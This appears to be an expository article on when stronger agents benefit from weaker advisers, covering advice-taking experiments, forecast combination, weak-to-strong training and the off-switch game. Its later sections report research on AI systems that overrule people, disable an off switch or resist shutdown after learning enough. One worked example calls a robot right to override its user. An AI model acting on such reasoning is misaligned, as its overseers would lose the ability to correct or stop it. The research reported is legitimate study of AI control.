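# When Stronger Agents Learn from Weaker Collaborators

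## What it means for a stronger party to learn from a weaker one

People, firms and computer systems often receive advice, corrections or training from others who do worse at the task than they do. A senior doctor hears an objection from a trainee, a large manufacturer picks up a technique from a small supplier, and an AI company trains a model on ratings from people the model outperforms. Statisticians, psychologists, management scholars and machine-learning researchers have all studied whether the better performer gains from this, mostly in separate literatures. The stronger party is the one that performs better on average at the task in question. This label describes only averages, so either party may know things that the other does not.

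Suppose a senior and a junior analyst answer the same yes-or-no questions. The senior is right 90% of the time and the junior 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a question the senior gets wrong is no harder or easier than usual for the junior. The questions then divide like this:

| | Junior right | Junior wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Senior right | 63% | 27% |
| Senior wrong | 7% | 3% |

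The two disagree on 34 of every 100 questions, and the senior is right on 27 of them. A senior who gave way at every disagreement would end up with the junior's answers and fall from 90% to 70%, while one who never gave way would stay at 90%. A senior who gave way only when the junior was right would reach 97%, so the junior's answers can add at most seven points.

The 7% depends on the assumption that the two agents' errors are independent. The senior is wrong on 10% of the questions, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0, if the junior gets all of those wrong too, to 10%, if it gets them all right. Because the accuracies differ by 20 points, the share of questions on which only the senior is right is always 20 points larger than the share on which only the junior is right. Even in the junior's best case, the senior is right in three out of four disagreements (30% of questions against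 10%), so the junior's disagreement alone is never a good enough reason to concede.

Researchers describe this overlap as error correlation: how far two parties' mistakes go together, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a simple measure of it,

$$k = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}},$$

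where $c_{obs}$ is the share of questions on which both parties are right or both are wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share that independent parties with the same accuracies would produce. For the senior and the junior $c_{exp}$ is 0.66. The measure is 0 if their errors are independent, about 0.41 if the junior can correct nothing, and about −0.18 if the junior can correct everything.

Low overlap in errors helps only if the senior can tell which disagreements to concede. In the earlier case of independent errors, the senior's accuracy alone is 90%. If it concedes 60% of the disagreements in which the junior is right and 10% of those in which the junior is wrong, it gains 4.2 points and loses 2.7, so its accuracy rises to 91.5%. If it concedes 20% of the disagreements in which the junior is wrong, it loses 5.4 points and its accuracy falls to 88.8%.

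Real pairs can start from a much better position than this one and still gain nothing. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from people and AI models on 3,957 items of the kind that come up in supervising AI, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. The most common answer among three human raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, so always choosing the better answer would have scored 78.0%. The researchers then tried rules for choosing whose answer to use, mostly by comparing confidence, in 260 configurations that also covered a second model and raters with AI assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after the fact, the average result was 0.3 points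 below the better single source.

So there are three questions to put to any study of a stronger and a weaker party:

1. Did the weaker party have something the stronger one lacked? What the weaker party gets right and the stronger party gets wrong is its complementary knowledge.
2. Could the stronger party tell when the weaker one was right? This ability is recognition.
3. Did the stronger party then use what it received? Uptake is how far it changes its answer or behaviour in response.

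The gain is lost if the answer to any of these questions is no. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the people had plenty to contribute, but it was not recognized.

### What a weaker party can offer

The junior in the example gives only a yes or a no. Real juniors usually give more, and what they give greatly affects how hard recognition is.

In the simplest case, the weaker party knows a fact that the stronger party doesn't. A nurse who has sat with a patient all night has seen things the consultant has not, even if the consultant is much better at diagnosis. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) treats such differences in available information as one source of gains from combining people with machine-learning systems. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists other sources identified in the same line of research,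 including different objectives and different models of the world. Facts have the advantage that the stronger party can often check them.

Two parties can also make different mistakes when they look at the same information. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) had people and image-recognition networks label the same noisy pictures, and estimated how strongly their underlying confidence in each label was correlated. The correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person can therefore be a useful partner for a network without any special knowledge. The accuracy gap limits this benefit, though. Adding AlexNet, a network with low accuracy, to one person did not always work better than adding a second person. Independent errors are also hard to recognise in individual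 cases, because the stronger party sees only that someone disagrees.

A weaker party may be unable to answer the question and still know where to look. For example, a trainee who has no diagnosis may still prompt one by remarking that a reading seems odd. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) lists several things an adviser can do besides supplying an estimate, such as helping to weigh options or acting as a sounding board. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) counts knowing who knows what as part of the knowledge a firm needs. The weaker party's accuracy on the final question is a poor measure of how useful its suggestions are, because the stronger party follows them up and can see whether they lead anywhere.

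A weaker party can also have authority over what is wanted. A client who can't draw a floor plan still decides whether the house has stairs, and that decision is part of what makes one plan right and another wrong. The 90/70 arithmetic doesn't apply here, because it assumes a correct answer that exists independently of both parties. Similarly, in AI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the goal of alignment as steering already capable models to do what people want. This authority doesn't extend to facts such as whether a beam will hold, which the client can still get wrong.

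### Learning, elicitation and compliance

Suppose the senior's answers improve after a month with the junior. The senior may have learned something. If so, the improvement should last after the junior leaves and extend to questions the senior couldn't answer before. Or the junior may have brought out an ability the senior already had, as when a mathematician who is asked "are you sure?" rechecks their work and finds a mistake. Machine-learning researchers call this elicitation. Or the senior may just be adopting the junior's answers, right or wrong, which is compliance.

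In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) classify the effects of training an AI model by what the model could practically produce beforehand, given a finite number of attempts. Training that makes such behaviour more frequent is elicitation, while training that brings new behaviour within reach is capability creation. The two are hard to tell apart when a behaviour almost never appears on a single attempt but does appear over many. Training can make that behaviour common, and the jump in test scores then looks like a new ability even though the model could already produce the behaviour.

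*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores alone cannot show whether training surfaced a hidden ability or taught a new one. A model with a hidden ability and a model with no ability can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data. The paper proposes measuring, in bits, how much usable structure the training examples put into the model. For each new example, the method takes the model's prediction error just before it trains on that example and subtracts the finished model's average error on fresh examples, then adds up the differences. A hidden ability may need very little new information to surface, whereas a missing one has to come from the data.

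Goel and colleagues separated elicitation from knowledge transfer more directly by training larger language models on labels from smaller ones. They sorted the test questions by whether the small model was right, and by whether the same large model was right when trained on correct answers instead. On questions that the small model got wrong and the correctly trained model got right, the large model trained on the small model's labels was right 71.9% of the time. The small model could not have supplied those answers, so this is elicitation. On questions that only the small model got right, the figure was 42.2%, which they attribute to the transfer of complementary knowledge. That second figure is probably somewhat inflated, because two training runs of one model will differ by chance on borderline questions, and with few options to choose from, some of the right answers will be luck. The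 small models had also already trained on the task and scored about four points higher than the large models did before training, so they were "weak" in size but not in accuracy.

A party is complying rather than learning if it follows wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) showed four language models earlier answers labelled as coming from friends, human experts or other language models. The models moved most readily towards the "expert" answers, even when those were wrong. They changed their answers because of the label, without learning anything about the question.

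### Too little weight and too much

Discounting means giving another party's input less weight than its accuracy deserves, and over-deference means giving it more. Psychologists measure the weight itself with numerical estimates. A person makes an initial estimate $i$, hears advice $a$ and settles on a final estimate $f$. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{f - i}{a - i}$$

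One of Yaniv's sample questions asks when the Suez Canal opened. Someone who first says 1905, hears an adviser say 1830 and settles on 1885 has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so the ideal weight would have been 0.48. Yaniv also found an average weight of 0.27 among 30 students answering questions like this, while the best weight, calculated from the true dates, averaged 0.44. Advisers and students were about equally accurate, so the students were discounting the advice.

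Giving advice a low weight is discounting only if the advice deserves more. A senior who never concedes gives the junior's views a weight of zero, which is correct if the senior has no way to recognise good objections. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers. On average across the seven, people moved 0.36 of the way towards the advice, when equal accuracy would have warranted 0.5. One adviser was deliberately made less accurate than the person it advised, and discounting its advice lost them little. Their accuracy neither rose nor fell, and an ideal statistical use of the advice would have scored only about one point higher. That adviser gave an estimate and a confidence rating but no facts or reasons, so the result is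 about the value of a weaker party's bare opinion.

The same party can cling too firmly to its own answer and also give too much weight to criticism. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave language models a two-option question, then advice, then a chance to answer again. Their main test model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it. Yet advice that contradicted the first answer lowered the model's confidence by more than the adviser's stated accuracy justified. How stubborn or suggestible such a model looks therefore depends on how the experimenter lays out the prompt.

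### Where the question arises

In reverse mentoring, a junior employee teaches or advises a senior one. Higher rank does not always mean greater ability in the subject being taught. An executive may be far better than a new recruit at running a division but far worse at using the software the division sells. In lessons on that software, the recruit may well be the stronger party, although the executive still has the power to ignore what the recruit teaches.

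Firms also learn from suppliers, customers, universities and smaller competitors. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and use it. Cohen and Levinthal argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. If they are right, the firms that know least about a field, and so have the most to learn, are also the least able to recognise what is worth learning.

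Weak-to-strong training means training a more capable AI model, the student, on labels from a less capable one, the supervisor. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced the set-up as a stand-in for people supervising systems that surpass them. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

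The ceiling is the score of the same student after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The formula leaves out the student's score before training. If the student had already scored 75%, the PGR would still be 0.6 even though training made it worse.

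The supervisor's accuracy does not determine the student's accuracy either, because a student may be unable to reproduce some of its supervisor's errors and so filters them out. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) constructs two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the kind of large errors the supervisor makes.

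With human feedback, people rate or correct a model's outputs, and developers train the model on the results. This is a main method for making language models follow instructions. It mixes two of the contributions above, because the raters have authority over what they want and are also estimating whether they got it. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. The person who asked for the program knows what it was for, but may be unable to tell whether the code does that or is safe to run.

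## The mathematics of weighing a weaker source

### Free information

Someone who reasons perfectly never expects to lose by hearing another opinion, however bad the source, as long as listening takes no time, money or effort. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had the idea earlier, in a note he never published, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to an early version in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

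Suppose a person has to pick one act $f$ from a fixed list, and can first learn which of several possible messages $E$ is true. Picking straight away earns the expected value of the act that looks best now. Waiting earns the expected value of the act that looks best after the message, averaged over the messages that might come. Good proved that waiting is never worse:

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

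After receiving a message, a person can still choose the act that looked best before it. Ignoring the message and taking that act has the same expected value as choosing without the message. Switching only when the message makes another act look better therefore has an expected value at least as high.

The senior and junior analysts are again right 90% and 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the senior is equally sure of every answer, the junior's opinion can't improve the senior's accuracy, because a disagreement is never enough reason to switch. But suppose the senior is 97.5% accurate on four-fifths of the questions and only 60% accurate on the rest, and knows which are which. When the junior disagrees on one of the hard questions, the senior's chance of being right drops to 39%, so the senior should switch. This raises accuracy on the hard questions from 60% to 70%, and overall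 accuracy from 90% to 92%. The gain comes from the senior knowing which of their own answers are shaky, since the junior is no more accurate than before.

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved the more general result that one source is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when the second amounts to a copy of the first with noise added. A weaker party's report is therefore useful for some decision, even if its accuracy is low, unless it is a noisy copy of what the stronger party already has.

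These results are about averages, so a true piece of evidence can still mislead someone in a particular case. They also rest on assumptions about the listener, and philosophers have tested which of these can be dropped. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the argument to evidence that the listener is unsure of. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, argues that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of learning. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that it also fails for agents who give extra weight to the worst case and for agents who aren't certain they will update their beliefs correctly.

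That last exception is probably the most common in practice. A senior who concedes too often when the junior is wrong becomes less accurate, and a senior who expects this is right not to ask.

### The best weight for a weaker estimate

Numerical estimates allow a compromise that yes-or-no answers don't. Let $s$ be the size (standard deviation) of the stronger party's errors and $t$ the size of the weaker party's, and let $r$ be the ordinary correlation between the two. Assume for now that neither party runs high or low on average. If the stronger party moves a share $w$ of the way towards the weaker party's number, the variance of the resulting error is

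$$V(w) = (1-w)^2 s^2 + w^2 t^2 + 2w(1-w)\,rst$$

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

$$w^* = \frac{s^2 - rst}{s^2 + t^2 - 2rst}$$

Bates and Granger (1969) introduced this way of combining forecasts, using two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and deriving the weights from each set's past errors. In the language of advice-taking, $w^*$ is the ideal weight of advice. For two equally accurate parties it is one half, whatever the correlation (short of a perfect one). For unequal parties the correlation matters a great deal. Here are the results when the weaker party's errors are twice as large ($s = 1$, $t = 2$), so that the stronger party alone has an error variance of 1:

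| Correlation $r$ | Best weight on the weaker party | Error variance at that weight | Error variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 0.93 | 1.95 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.54 | 2.15 |

If the two parties' errors are independent and the weaker party's error variance is four times the stronger party's, the stronger party should move a fifth of the way toward the weaker party's estimate, which cuts its own error variance by a fifth. Moving halfway would make it less accurate than ignoring the weaker party.

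At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker party's number is useless. When the stronger party is too high by 1, the weaker party is on average also too high by 1 (in general, by $rt/s$), so the gap between their numbers is no guide to whether the stronger party is too high or too low. This happens whenever $r = s/t$, so the larger the weaker party's errors, the lower the correlation at which its number becomes useless.

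Above that correlation the best weight is negative, because the weaker party tends to make the stronger party's mistakes in exaggerated form. At $r = 0.7$, when the stronger party's estimate is too high by 1, the weaker party's is usually too high by about 1.4. If the stronger party's estimate is 100 and the weaker party's is 111, both are probably too high. The best weight on the weaker estimate is then about −0.18, which gives a combined estimate of 98. The weaker estimate is informative here, even though moving towards it would do harm. I doubt many people use advice this way, and it is risky without a good estimate of the correlation. If the errors were independent, the same weight would raise the error variance to about 1.53.

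How much does a wrong weight cost? Rearranging the variance formula gives

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + (s^2 + t^2 - 2rst)(w - w^*)^2$$

The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the best weight, $w^*$. When $w^*$ is positive, the stronger party therefore gains from any weight between zero and $2w^*$, and does worse than it would alone beyond that. With independent errors in the example above, the limit is 0.4, so the plain average, which uses a weight of 0.5, does harm. Giving the weaker party too little weight loses some of the possible gain but does no harm, and half the best weight still secures three-quarters of that gain.

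A weaker party whose estimates are consistently too high or too low should get less weight, unless the stronger party knows the bias and can subtract it. If the weaker party's errors are independent and it also overestimates by 2 on average, its ideal weight falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

Nobody knows $s$, $t$ and $r$ exactly. Forecasters estimate them from past errors, often with disappointing results. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes what economists call the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones. The econometrician Elliott notes that Bates and Granger had already seen this in their own paper. In one of their examples, an equal mix of two forecasts had an error variance of 150, against 188 for the better forecast alone. Simple combinations do better partly because a weight estimated from a short record will be off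 by some amount, and under the penalty formula the square of that amount adds to the error. A plain average avoids this estimation error. It does well when the forecasts are about equally good, since the ideal weight is then close to one half, but this doesn't justify averaging with a much weaker party.

### Averaging or choosing

People without a record of past errors tend either to average a second opinion with their own or to choose between the two. Soll and Larrick (2009) built a model of which works better, called PAR after its three ingredients: the probability of picking out the more accurate judge, the size of the difference in accuracy, and redundancy, meaning how far the two judges' errors overlap. Choosing is better when the accuracy gap is wide, the errors overlap heavily, and it is easy to tell who is more accurate. Soll and Larrick were surprised by how often averaging worked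 better.

With $s = 1$, $t = 2$ and independent errors, as above, averaging gives an error variance of 1.25. Someone who picks the better judge with probability $p$ can expect an error variance of $p + 4(1-p)$, which is lower only if $p$ is above about 92%. So even with a partner whose errors are twice as large, a person should choose one judge over averaging only if they are quite sure who the better judge is. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 75%.

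If the stronger party knows for certain that it is stronger, averaging is useful only when the result is more accurate than its own estimate. With independent errors, this requires the weaker party's errors to be less than 1.73 times as large as the stronger party's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.30.

Many people underrate averaging because they misunderstand it. In the experiments of *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, participants often wrongly concluded that the average of two estimates is only as accurate as the average judge. That is true only when both estimates fall on the same side of the truth. If the truth is 100 and the estimates are 110 and 120, the judges are off by 10 and 20, and the average is off by 15. If the estimates are 90 and 120, the judges are off by the same amounts, but their estimates bracket the truth, so the average is off by only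 5. The misconception became less common when the experimenters made bracketing easier to see.

### Comparing confidence

Two people who disagree on a yes-or-no question can't average their answers, but they can compare how confident they are. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied this with a simple visual task in which pairs of people jointly decided what they had seen. Their model assumes that each person communicates their confidence, defined as the strength of their impression divided by the noise in their vision. The pair adds the two confidences, counting one answer as positive and the other as negative, and chooses the answer that matches the sign of the total.

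Let $a$ be the stronger observer's sensitivity and $b$ the weaker one's, where sensitivity is one divided by the size of the noise. The total contains a signal proportional to $a + b$. It also contains one unit of noise from each person, and two independent units of noise combine to $\sqrt{2}$. The pair's sensitivity, in the form given in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, is therefore

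$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This exceeds $a$ only if $b/a$ is greater than $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41%. An ideal pair would share their raw impressions and know how noisy each person's vision was. The pair's sensitivity would be $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which is more than $a$ as long as the weaker person sees anything at all and the noise is independent.

| Weaker person's sensitivity (stronger = 1) | Pair sharing confidence | Ideal pair |
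|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.03 |

Confidence sharing fails for very unequal pairs because it counts a poor observer's confidence as much as a good observer's. If one partner has half the other's sensitivity (errors twice as large), adding their confidence gives the weaker partner a weight of one third, when the ideal is one fifth. The 41% threshold is the point at which this weight reaches twice the ideal, so it is a special case of the $2w^*$ limit. In theory, the pair can fix this by multiplying the weaker person's confidence by $b/a$ before adding it, but they have to know how good each of them is.

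The experiment fitted this pattern. In *Optimally interacting minds*, pairs with nearly equal sensitivity did better together than either member alone, even without feedback on their decisions, but pairs with very different sensitivities did worse than their better member. People do seem to make some allowance for a partner's reliability. *Does interaction matter?* compared discussion with a mechanical rule that always takes the more confident answer. The two were equally accurate for well-matched pairs, but discussion was more accurate for mismatched pairs. The study also found that people took account of how credible their partner's confidence was.

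Confidence can also be a misleading guide. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) paired people who never talked to each other and took the more confident member's answer to each question. This usually beat the better individual, but it did worse on questions that most people got wrong, because confidence followed how widely others shared an answer rather than whether it was correct. A weaker party who knows the unpopular right answer may therefore state it with little confidence on the questions where the stronger party most needs it.

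### When only the weaker party knows the goal

In all of these cases, both parties are estimating the same fact. The weaker party's position is different when the unknown is what that party wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that aims only to benefit a person but is uncertain about that person's preferences. The machine has a plan worth $U$ to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the person to approve it or press the switch. The person knows $U$, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

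Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates the game with a hotel booking, and Neth works through the numbers. Rob, a robot assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve with 60% probability, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

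The gain of 8 is the harm Rob avoids: a 40% chance of a hotel that Alice dislikes, by 20 on average. In general, if the person always chooses correctly, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome of the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem on free information.

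Now suppose Rob is nearly sure that Alice will like the hotel, with values ranging from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask if Alice always answers correctly, but he gains only 0.5 by doing so. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, and Rob does better by booking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. For the riskier hotel, asking is worth $18 - 26\epsilon$, so Rob should ask even if Alice is wrong 30% of the time. The more uncertain the machine is about what the person wants, the more mistakes she can make and still be worth asking.

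Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula for a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how sharply the person's chance of approving rises as the plan gets better, and $P(C)$ is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring helps when the machine is uncertain and the person's answers track what is good for them, but not when the machine is fairly sure and the person answers more or less at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, for several other models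 of human error, that the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the game where the machine sees a noisy signal of the person's preferences, and found that the machine created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

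### Listening is different from obeying

Neth points out a gap in the analogy with free information. Good's theorem covers someone who hears a message and then chooses freely from the original options. A machine that defers gives up that choice, because it can't book if Alice says no. The theorem therefore gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice, but not to do what she says. Suppose Rob is nearly sure about the hotel and Alice gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. Deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. Even after a no, booking is worthwhile on average, since there is about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, by 45 on average, and an 84% chance that she would dislike it, by only 5.

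Rob is right to overrule Alice here, given Rob's beliefs, but Neth worries about where those beliefs come from. The off-switch game was appealing because the machine would defer even if designers hadn't specified people's preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

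The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side private information. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

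| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. The person's best policy is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person then knows from a request that the code is new, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. If the two could share everything they knew, they would run only compatible code and average 2.

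Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can decide alone without loss. When neither does, giving either party more information never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach, much as in Good's theorem. But more information can lower the payoff they actually get if the person ignores what the machine's request reveals.

### Fully updated deference

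This work implies that if the person can pass on everything they know, the pair loses nothing by having the machine never defer. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep a machine deferential by making it uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised a more general form of the problem, which he called "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

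Suppose a machine has two equally likely theories of what people want, and a plan that is perfect under one is worthless under the other. If it guesses, it can expect half the maximum value. If it lets people switch it off and pursue their own goals, it might expect 60%, which would be a reason to accept shutdown. But it could expect nearly 100% if it stays on, learns from people which theory is right, and then acts. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

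Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a version of this problem. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information. They wrote that if there are other sources, the machine may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

None of this is a problem if the machine ends up with the right answer, since it will then do what people want. The danger is that it learns everything it can from people and still gets their values wrong because it interprets them by a faulty rule. Russell's main reply is that a well-designed machine should start with a broad range of possibilities and narrow them gradually. It could become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth at the start. While uncertain, it would act cautiously and ask permission for anything that might do harm, including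 further observation unless that was guaranteed to be harmless. Russell adds that if the machine's final estimate of human values were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops asking well before it is certain, once further evidence is no longer worth gathering. Its remaining uncertainty then makes no difference to its behaviour. He also expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to end up far from real human values. According to the article, the central question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that people can't correct. Russell's 99.9% figure doesn't settle this, because it rests on the assumption that the error stays small in whatever outcome the machine picks. A machine searching for the outcome that scores highest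 on a slightly wrong measure may well pick one where the measure is most wrong.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses a small game to show how a single programming error can remove the incentive to defer. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the person's preferences that only the person knows. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate the bad outcome as +54. The machine then takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it calculates both possible values as higher than 1. In 5% of games the machine is faulty and the action is also harmful. These games contribute −2.5 to the average payoff, which outweighs anything the person can gain in the rest.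 Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty machine calculates that it should ignore that too.

Russell could fairly say that this machine was badly designed, because it assigned zero probability to such an error. Carey responds that a machine would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is computationally infeasible. An off switch is also meant for mistakes the designers didn't foresee. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine of this kind would accept shutdown, including that it can work out the person's values from what it observes, and notes that such machines can often fail to meet them.

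Carey would rather have programmers build obedience in directly, with a small shutdown module they can check separately from the rest of the system. When the machine in the game has to obey the shutdown command, the person can expect 0.9 instead of a loss. This advantage disappears if the machine can avoid the situation in which the command works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed machine switch itself off and do nothing useful. If the reward matches what the machine would otherwise have received, the machine will get around the button for the slightest benefit.

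## Laboratory experiments on advice from less powerful or less able people

### The standard design

Most laboratory experiments on advice use the same procedure that Yaniv used for the Suez Canal question. A participant, usually called the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer.

Judges usually move too little toward the advice they receive, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called egocentric discounting. Average weights of advice mostly fall between about 0.2 and 0.4, although equally accurate advice should get 0.5. Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute this to judges knowing their own reasons for an answer but not being able to see the adviser's. Judges still gave good advisers more weight than poor ones, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

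Few individual answers are close to the average. Soll and Larrick found that the weights people give to advice bunch around 0, 0.5 and 1, which means people mostly ignore the advice, split the difference or adopt it outright. An average weight of 0.3 could come from a group that ignores the advice 60% of the time, splits the difference 20% and adopts it 20%.

If the judge's and the adviser's errors are independent, a weight of 0.3 is about right for an adviser whose errors are one and a half times as large as the judge's. So the usual finding doesn't show that people neglect advisers who are worse than they are. To test that, researchers have to vary the adviser's ability or the judge's standing and see whether the weight changes as it should.

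### Power and confidence

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies testing the prediction that power makes people more confident in their own judgement and therefore less willing to take advice.

The first was a survey of 208 people about to start a graduate business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. Participants rated their confidence in their own judgement and their power at work, including their say over pay and hiring. About four coworkers per participant rated how much that person took colleagues' opinions into account. People who reported more power received slightly lower ratings, by 0.05 points for each extra point of power on six-point scales. This link was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how good a leader the person seemed. They left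 out ratings from bosses and subordinates, so the survey covers only how people treat advice from peers.

In the second study, 63 undergraduates estimated tuition fees at seven American universities. They then saw what they believed were another student's answers, which were actually the true fees rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. The average weight of advice was 0.45. It was about 0.06 lower for each additional point on the seven-point scale students used to rate their own power in their relationships.

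Neither study could show that power was the cause, so the researchers manipulated it in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 3, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Before seeing advice, some wrote about a time they had power over others, some about a time they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. The advice was again correct. In Study 4, 126 students did the tuition task and a similar writing exercise, without a control group. Their advice came from earlier students' real answers, which varied in quality.

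| | Low power | Control | High power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3: weight of advice | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Study 3: confidence (1–7) | 3.90 | 3.96 | 4.32 |
| Study 4: weight of advice | 0.25 | – | 0.19 |
| Study 4: confidence (1–7) | 3.18 | – | 3.78 |

The groups' first estimates were about equally accurate, so the high-power group had no good reason for its extra confidence. In Study 4, participants also guessed how many of their seven first estimates were within $2,000 of the truth. The high-power group overestimated by 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for the low-power group.

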